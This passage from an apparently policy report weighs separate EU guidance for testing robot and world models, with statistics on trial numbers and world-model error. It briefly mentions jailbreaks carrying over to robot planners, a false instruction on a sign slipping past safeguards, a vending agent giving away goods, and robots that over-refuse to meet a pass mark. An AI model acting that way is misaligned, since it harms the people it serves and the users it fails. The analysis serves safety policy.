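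*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match between predicted and real success rates for another world model, HF-WM, with a correlation of 0.983 across six RoboArena policies, each compared in 90 matched sessions. HF-WM predicted what would happen in each session from the first image and the sequence of actions. The policies therefore did not have to react to generated images, which makes the test easier than one in which they do.

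When the policy does react, an error can change the rest of the test. Suppose the world model makes a cup vanish. The policy may stop or reach for something else, and every later result concerns a situation that would not have occurred. *PiL-World* (2026) measures how much of a simulated run is usable by recording when judges notice the first obvious error, such as an object that disappears. If they notice it at frame 100 of 400, only the first quarter of the run is reliable. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere even in the Veo runs, which lasted eight seconds.

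Errors can also make a policy look better than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world-model predictions with results from a conventional robot simulator. The baseline world model sometimes showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, its predictions followed this line:

predicted success rate = 0.919 × reference success rate + 0.087

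A policy that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The error is largest for weak policies, which are the most important for a test to identify. The improved model in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The Veo simulator underestimated success while this baseline overestimated it, so evaluators cannot simply apply a correction for one world model to another.

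A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still predict the wrong kind of failure. A policy that stops short of a glass and one that crushes it have both failed, but only the second leaves broken glass. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared five policies and found that the world model with the best correlation for success rates, 0.597, reached only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. Execution failures matter particularly for injuries because they include mistakes in the movement itself.

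Many developers want to use another AI model to judge the generated videos, which adds a source of error. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives examples in which objects fell apart after the robot touched them and the judge correctly detected this. But in other cases, an OpenAI model gave high scores for task completion although almost nothing in the scene had changed.

### How many trials a low failure rate requires

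Suppose a robot maker wants to show that a dangerous failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. The earlier calculation for warehouse robots counted operating hours. For n independent trials at a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure is:

(1 − 0.001)^n

This chance falls to 5 per cent at:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The maker therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At five minutes each, these trials take 250 hours for one robot in one setting, or just over 31 eight-hour days.

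| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below this figure, with 95% confidence | Time at five minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

By this measure, the 100 real trials in which π0 never completed the dangerous handover are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. A single failure would raise the required number of trials from about 3,000 to about 4,740. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A maker who wants a good chance of passing must therefore build a much safer robot or plan a longer test that allows for some failures.

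To distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent, researchers need about 356 independent trials per policy, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Robotics researchers usually run far fewer. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when a policy succeeds half the time. With 100 trials, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes a warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

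UA.News reports a 96 per cent success rate for humanoid robots in Mercedes-Benz factories, which means 40 failures in every 1,000 tasks. Most of these may be harmless, such as putting a part in the wrong tray, but the figure does not separate them from dangerous failures.

Researchers can use fewer trials if they record more than success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a case in which researchers needed 18 trials to detect a difference with a graded score, compared with 80 when they recorded only success or failure. Safety testers could record how close a robot came to a person instead of waiting for a collision. They would then need evidence of how near misses relate to accidents, and this relationship may differ between robots.

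The figure of 3,000 also assumes that the trials are independent. As *Physical AI* points out, trials that share an operator or a setup may not be. If a technician aligns a camera well in the morning, the next 100 trials may all benefit. A common approximation for trials in equal batches is:

effective number = number of trials / (1 + (batch size − 1) × correlation)

If 3,000 trials are run in batches of 100, with a correlation of 0.05 within each batch, they provide about as much information as 504 independent trials. With no failures, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent, a limit six times higher than the maker intended to show.

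Results from one kitchen are also little evidence of how a robot will perform in another. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over a range of real environments, which can differ in their objects, lighting and layout. A maker would need 2,500 hours of testing to support a separate claim for each of ten kitchens. It could instead spread 3,000 trials over many randomly chosen kitchens, but the result would apply only to the average. A robot could meet the target overall and still fail every time in one kitchen out of 2,000.

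Running more trials in a world model doesn't correct the model's errors. If the true rate of dangerous failures is 1 in 1,000 and the world model reproduces only half of them, a million simulated trials would give a precise estimate of the wrong rate, 1 in 2,000.

A developer can look for such errors by running some tests both in simulation and on a real robot. This works well for common failures, but a small comparison is unlikely to help with rare ones. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 92 per cent chance that 80 real trials will contain no failures, leaving the developer with no real failure to check the simulated ones against.

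## The case for and against separate evaluation guidance

Separate evaluation guidance would describe how developers can test a model's ability to control machines or predict the physical world. It could recommend types of robot or simulator, numbers of trials and a format for the results. Most published policy positions address the related questions of whether robots need mandatory safety tests and how many EU laws should apply to them.

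In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call on governments to require safety tests and certification before embodied AI reaches the public. Each system would come with a model card that describes its training, its safety results and the settings it is designed for. The requirements would depend on the danger, so a children's toy and a self-driving limousine would face different tests.

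Industry associations have asked for fewer overlapping rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), whose signatories include the engineering associations EUnited and Orgalim, urged EU lawmakers in March to leave AI in regulated products to the law for each sector. The VDMA, the German machinery industry association, asked for the same change at least for machinery, and the 2026 amendment made that change for machinery. Neither statement discusses evaluating general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence of how these associations would view guidance on it.

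### Five premises

The argument for separate guidance rests on five premises:

1. Some broad robot models and world models fall outside the Commission's test for general-purpose models, or their status is unclear.
2. The existing evaluation duties do not specify physical tests.
3. A shared model can spread some physical harms at scale.
4. Product law tests the finished machine and not the model that many machines share.
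5. The AI Office is the right body to fill the gap.

Even if all five are true, one document may not solve the problem. The evaluation duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Commission cannot extend them to other models through non-binding guidelines. Advice on test methods would therefore not close gaps in coverage, because it would create no duty for a policy model that does not qualify as general-purpose.

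### Broad models outside the general-purpose test

A policy model that outputs only movements does not meet the Commission's criterion for general-purpose AI models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues more generally that even a frontier model could in principle be too narrow to belong to this category.

Limited generality does not seem to be the only reason policy models fall outside the category. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey of the field, found that they had not reached full generality in physical tasks, but the Act requires only "significant" generality. Even if policy models improve, their output will still be movements, so the criterion will still suggest that they are not general-purpose.

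The Commission can include such a model as an exception. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an early draft, shows how this might work. It proposed a test based on text and images, and gave the example of a model trained only on speech, which did not meet the test. The AI Office would still have treated this model as general-purpose because benchmarks showed that it could do a similar range of tasks to text models, about as well. The final criterion covers speech, so the example no longer illustrates the exception, and the Commission did not replace it.

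The same reasoning is hard to apply to robots. A tester can put the same questions to a speech model and a text model and compare the answers, but there is no common scale for folding towels and summarising contracts. So a company would struggle to show whether its robot policy model is as general as a language model.

The premise is therefore largely correct, but it is mainly an argument for a clearer classification rule. Adding a worked example of a broad policy model to the scope guidelines would help more than a document on test methods.

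### Duties without physical tests

The Code of Practice does not expressly require a test with a robot, but it does not prescribe a particular benchmark for biological weapons or cyberattacks either. Every signatory must assess those two risks, whereas a signatory may conclude that robot control creates no systemic risk and then not test for it.

A rule about when to test could change that conclusion, but better test methods would not. For example, the rule could call for testing when a provider advertises its model for robots or knows that customers use it in ports and power stations.

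Perlo and colleagues suggest that physical evaluations cover subjects such as the transfer of skills from simulation to reality, resistance to attacks, whether a robot stays within its intended operating conditions, and the durability of its hardware. Some of these depend on the machine, so guidance for model providers would need a shorter list. For example, the provider of a planning model can test whether a false instruction on a sign gets past the model's safeguards, but it cannot test a robot arm that a customer has yet to choose.

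Sceptics could say that a safe language model would make a safe robot, so the usual tests are enough. Perlo and colleagues accept that the risks overlap considerably, but point out that using a model in a robot creates risks of its own. Tests of the policy model π0 support their point, since the model needed separate training to refuse dangerous tasks.

### Physical harm at scale

If 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous movement on any given day, an average of one will do so each day. If the robots fail independently, a day with 100 dangerous movements is practically impossible. But if they all run the same model and react to the same rare trigger, such as an unusual emergency broadcast, nothing happens on most days and all 10,000 fail together about once in 27 years.

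Both cases have the same average number of failures, but hospitals and emergency services would find 10,000 accidents on one day much harder to handle. The simultaneous failure is also closer to the Act's idea of systemic risk than the scattered kerb accidents in the earlier fleet example.

Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that commercial robots and driving assistants inherit their language models' weakness to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. An attacker using a jailbreak would not have to wait for a rare trigger, and a jailbreak that works on one company's robot may also work on other companies' robots with the same planner. This weakness comes from the planner's ability to follow open-ended instructions, so it is more closely linked to the model's advanced capabilities than an error such as misjudging a kerb.

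The attacker can do only limited damage because they must reach each robot, in person or over a network, and robots with different commands and safety controllers will not all respond the same way. Perlo and colleagues add that limited batteries, on-board computing and range of motion currently restrict what robots can do. The premise is therefore strongest for a planner shared by many connected machines, and weak for a policy model that sorts parts in one factory.

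### Tests of the machine and tests of the model

In the example of the 10,000 robots, testing a single robot would give the same failure rate whether the failures were linked or independent, so a manufacturer that tests only its own machine cannot tell which they are.

It may also miss a fault that all the manufacturers could find together. Suppose that 20 robot makers use the same planner, and that a fault in it causes a dangerous movement once in 20,000 trials on every machine. If each maker runs 3,000 trials, its chance of seeing the fault even once is:

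1 − e^(−3,000 / 20,000) ≈ 14 per cent

If the makers pooled their 60,000 trials, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Real machines would not all fail at the same rate, so the benefit would be smaller. But pooling is possible only if the makers record their trials in a compatible way, and product law does not require them to share the results.

Perlo and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to evaluate advanced robots. Manufacturers themselves assess whether most machines meet the EU's machinery rules, so there is even less independent testing than Perlo and colleagues suggest when they describe independent bodies as doing this work.

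However, testing the model alone would miss a great deal. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only in real use. They describe an AI agent that Anthropic set up to run a vending machine. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it also gave away a games console. A planner that performed well in a laboratory chosen by the AI Office could fail in a hospital for similar reasons.

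Liability law also gives model suppliers a reason to test. According to *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, an article on surgical robots by the law firm Sidley, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly recognises software as a product from December 2026. People could therefore bring a strict liability claim over a robot's AI component even if it complies with the AI Act. But they can claim only after an injury, and a small supplier might be unable to pay if thousands of machines failed on the same day.

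The premise is correct, and the best response is to add shared tests of the model to the tests of the machine. A robot maker would still need to test its own brakes, gripper and safety controller.

### The AI Office's role

The AI Office is better placed than national authorities to notice when accidents with several manufacturers' products involve the same planner, because it supervises every provider of general-purpose models in the EU and can demand access to their models.

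The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on software agents as preliminary, but a call for tenders on AI safety already includes a lot (a separate contract) for evaluating agents' safety and security. The AI Office could commission similar work on robots without a change to the law.

Staff and equipment are the main obstacles. Under Recital 29 of the 2026 amendment, the Commission should give the AI Office enough money and permanent technical staff, subject to the budget. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can readily supply the expertise needed to oversee AI agents. Testing robots would add the cost of machines, test halls and insurance.

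Perlo and colleagues leave open who should do the testing. They suggest a national laboratory within an existing AI safety institute, or private companies, and would direct some research through sector regulators, such as those for healthcare and construction. The AI Office is suited to setting expectations about a shared model, but not to judging whether a particular humanoid can safely carry a pan. For machinery, it would have to work with the officials who prepare the new AI requirements. Those officials also work for the Commission, so this should be easier than coordination between separate regulators.

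### Neutral rules and local harm

One argument against separate guidance is that the Act is technology-neutral. Its definition of an AI system covers effects on both physical and virtual environments. Guidance on robots would create new boundaries to settle, for instance for a planner that directs both a humanoid robot and a booking system. Makers of drones and exoskeletons might then ask for their own guidance. *Physical AI*, an article by the law firm CMS, already lists seven areas of law that can apply to a single robot, from product safety to competition law.

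Technological neutrality is a stronger argument against new legal duties than against separate evaluation guidance. The AI Office has sought evaluations specific to agents without creating a legal category for agents. The Commission's criterion for general-purpose models is also not neutral, since it covers models that generate language, images or video but not those that generate movement.

Opponents can also point to the flexibility of the current guidelines. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary", so it can classify a broad policy model as general-purpose whenever the evidence supports this. This flexibility helps the Commission more than it helps a start-up, which needs to know before training whether to keep records of its data.

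The strongest argument against separate guidance is that most robot injuries are local. A dropped crate harms the person underneath it, and product law already covers that case. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) tells manufacturers that until harmonised standards appear, they must base their risk assessments on current technical standards. They must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

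If the AI Office wrote its own rules on dropped crates, manufacturers would have to reconcile two sets of tests for the same hazard. Guidance on general-purpose models should therefore leave such accidents to product law and focus on failures that could occur in many machines.

### The cost to smaller firms

DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories quote a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk AI system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. Over five years, the total would be up to €1.07 million. They also quote a study for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which puts the initial cost at €600,000, including more than €200,000 for external assessments, and the loss of profit at 30 to 40 per cent.

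These estimates come from a lobbying document and concern high-risk systems, so they do not measure the cost of evaluating a general-purpose model. Even so, they show why a small robot maker might fear another round of tests.

Which companies bear the cost of separate guidance depends on its form. Guidance in the Code's safety chapter would affect only a few providers, and companies that can train a model with 10^25 FLOP can usually afford to test it. A broader definition of general-purpose models would affect much smaller companies. The Commission moved in the other direction in 2025, when it raised the compute threshold from the draft's 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that this reduced the number of models likely to qualify.

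During the negotiations on the amendment, the VDMA warned that a "halfway solution" could cause more confusion than it removed, and preferred the original rules to a complicated compromise. Guidance for robot models could also cause more confusion than it removed if the Commission published it while still writing different requirements for machinery.

Allinson (2021), in *Proposed new European laws will cause ‘severe damage’ to industry*, reported that the International Federation of Robotics, the VDMA's robotics association and other industry groups already expected serious harm from the draft AI Act and machinery rules. Lawmakers have since changed both the Act and its treatment of machinery.

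Some of the industry's complaints support the case for clearer guidance. In PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen, the VDMA's deputy executive director, complains that the Act causes uncertainty and delays the use of industrial AI. Guidance that explained which models qualify and what evidence is enough would reduce that uncertainty. Metrology News reports that the VDMA is also calling for a coordinated national and European robotics strategy because it sees humanoids as a key technology.

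### The risk of choosing the wrong tests

If the Commission set a pass mark for refusing dangerous instructions, developers would train their robots to reach it. A kitchen robot that refused to hand a cook a knife might then score well. The pass mark would also be hard to remove once companies had built their testing around it.

This concern has some support from regulators and researchers. In 2025 the AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to be reliable criteria for classifying general-purpose models. Scores on robot benchmarks also depend on the machine used. Perlo and colleagues find that existing robot standards reflect today's robots, and that even recent updates do not address highly autonomous machines with advanced reasoning.

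They conclude that standards should adapt faster, not that developers should wait. They think repeatedly testing every possible situation is unsuitable for robots in changing environments, so developers increasingly need statistical evidence of safe behaviour. Guidance could therefore omit pass marks and instead list what providers should report: the number of trials, the machine, the conditions and any near misses. Christoph's proposal for a common reporting format would suit this approach, and a fixed review date would make it easier to replace measures that are no longer useful.

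Waiting is also risky. Perlo and colleagues note that technical solutions often appear only after a risk has emerged at scale. They consider whether competition might make robots safer, as privacy has become a selling point for Apple, but worry that companies will rush products to market instead. Both effects are plausible, since customers can easily notice when a robot drops plates but cannot notice a flaw that would appear in 10,000 homes on the same day.

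### World models and 3D scene models

A world model or 3D scene model that only generates scenes does not need a robot test. Its risks depend on whether people use the output as media, as training material or as evidence that a robot is safe.

#### Synthetic media

An interactive video world model could generate deceptive or abusive footage. The AI Act already requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, and the 2026 amendment gives those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 another four months to comply.

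The new ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material also gives providers a strong reason to test. According to Recital 12 of the amendment, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards if this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. A provider can hardly know whether an output is reproducible without trying to produce it. For child sexual abuse material, Recital 13 accepts evaluations that check compliance with the ban, where national law allows them.

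The ban also covers "similar material", which might include a realistic 3D figure of a real person. None of this requires guidance on physical capabilities. Advice on testing interactive scenes could help, though, because a user can gradually change a scene after the first prompt has passed a filter.

#### Training other systems

A world model can pass on the same error to robots with different policy models. If it never generates slippery floors, ten companies may train ten different policies on its output and all end up with robots that fall on ice. A check for shared policy models would not reveal this common cause.

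Guidance could recommend that suppliers of training simulators list known physics errors and the conditions they have tested. Perlo and colleagues think high-fidelity simulation and video-based training deserve a separate review with its own policy recommendations. A separate review is sensible because the people who need this information are mainly robot developers.

#### Safety evidence

A developer that uses a world model to test a robot needs to know how well simulated failures match real ones. Useful guidance would recommend that the developer report comparisons with real trials separately for each kind of failure and limit its safety claims to the conditions those comparisons cover.

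A 3D scene model needs different checks. If it makes a doorway three centimetres too wide, a robot that clears the simulated doorway by two centimetres may hit the real frame. If it omits a glass door, the simulation will miss any collision with that door. A tester can compare the scene's distances and collision surfaces with measurements of the real room. But even an accurate scene will give poor results if the physics engine uses the wrong friction, so the tester also has to check the engine.

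Whoever relies on a simulator as safety evidence should have the duty to validate it. The developer of a world model for games, for example, may not know that a robotics company uses the model to test forklifts.

### Five options

The options below can be combined. They differ most in whom they affect and in whether they would lead to any tests.

| Option | Legal basis | Speed | Coverage | Cost |
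|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new guidance | Article 55 and the current Code of Practice | Immediate | Systemic-risk models, with robot tests if the provider considers them relevant | No new direct cost, but continued uncertainty |
| Revised general-purpose criterion | Commission guidelines under Article 96 | Probably months | More policy models, and perhaps latent world models and 3D scene models | Documentation and copyright duties for more developers, including small ones |
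| Physical-capability supplement to the Code | Article 56, voluntary | Probably slower than guidelines | Mainly signatories with systemic-risk models | Tests for a few large developers |
| Provisions in the machinery delegated act | Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, binding | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI systems in machinery | Compliance costs for robot makers, including small ones |
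| Shared testing standard for models and machines | Standards under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, voluntary | Probably years | Potentially all the models and machines discussed here | Expensive to develop, but could reduce repeated tests |

Without new guidance, the AI Office would have to question providers one at a time. This could work while only a few general-purpose planners control robots, but each provider would have to learn the Office's expectations in private.

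Revising the criterion would be quick, but it would solve only the classification problem. A newly included policy model would face mandatory safety evaluations only if it also carried systemic risk.

A supplement to the Code would address testing most directly. It could specify when robot control needs an assessment and what the results should include. But Recital 41 of the amendment describes codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company could decline to sign. Drafting could also be slow, since more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the first Code.

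The machinery delegated act is the only option in the table that would create new binding safety requirements. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the text, the Commission can adopt such acts for five years from 27 July 2026, and this power is extended automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission could therefore start with general requirements and add more detailed ones as test methods improve.

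However, the power covers requirements for high-risk AI systems, not for general-purpose models. The Commission could require a robot maker to show that its system is accurate and robust, but the maker would still have to get evidence about a purchased model from the supplier. The delegated act would also not cover toys, cars or medical devices. Sidley considers the boundary between machinery AI and medical-device AI unsettled, so it may be unclear whether the act covers some hospital robots.

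A shared standard could cover all these products and let developers pool results. Under Recital 21 of the amendment, the Commission should request joint standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and a product law in Annex I. But most robot makers no longer face both sets of requirements, because the amendment moved machinery to Section B. The Commission would therefore probably have to write a broader request that expressly included machinery and general-purpose models.

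The options would have very different effects on a company with 30 employees that sells a broad policy model to 12 robot makers. If the model outputs only movements, the company probably has no duties under the current model rules. A revised criterion could require it to document the model and summarise its training data, but not to run a safety test. A supplement to the Code would probably not affect the company unless it chose to follow the advice. Under the delegated act, each of the 12 customers might ask for different evidence about the same model. With a shared standard, the company could test the model once on a few reference machines and give every customer the same report. Each customer would then test its own robot.
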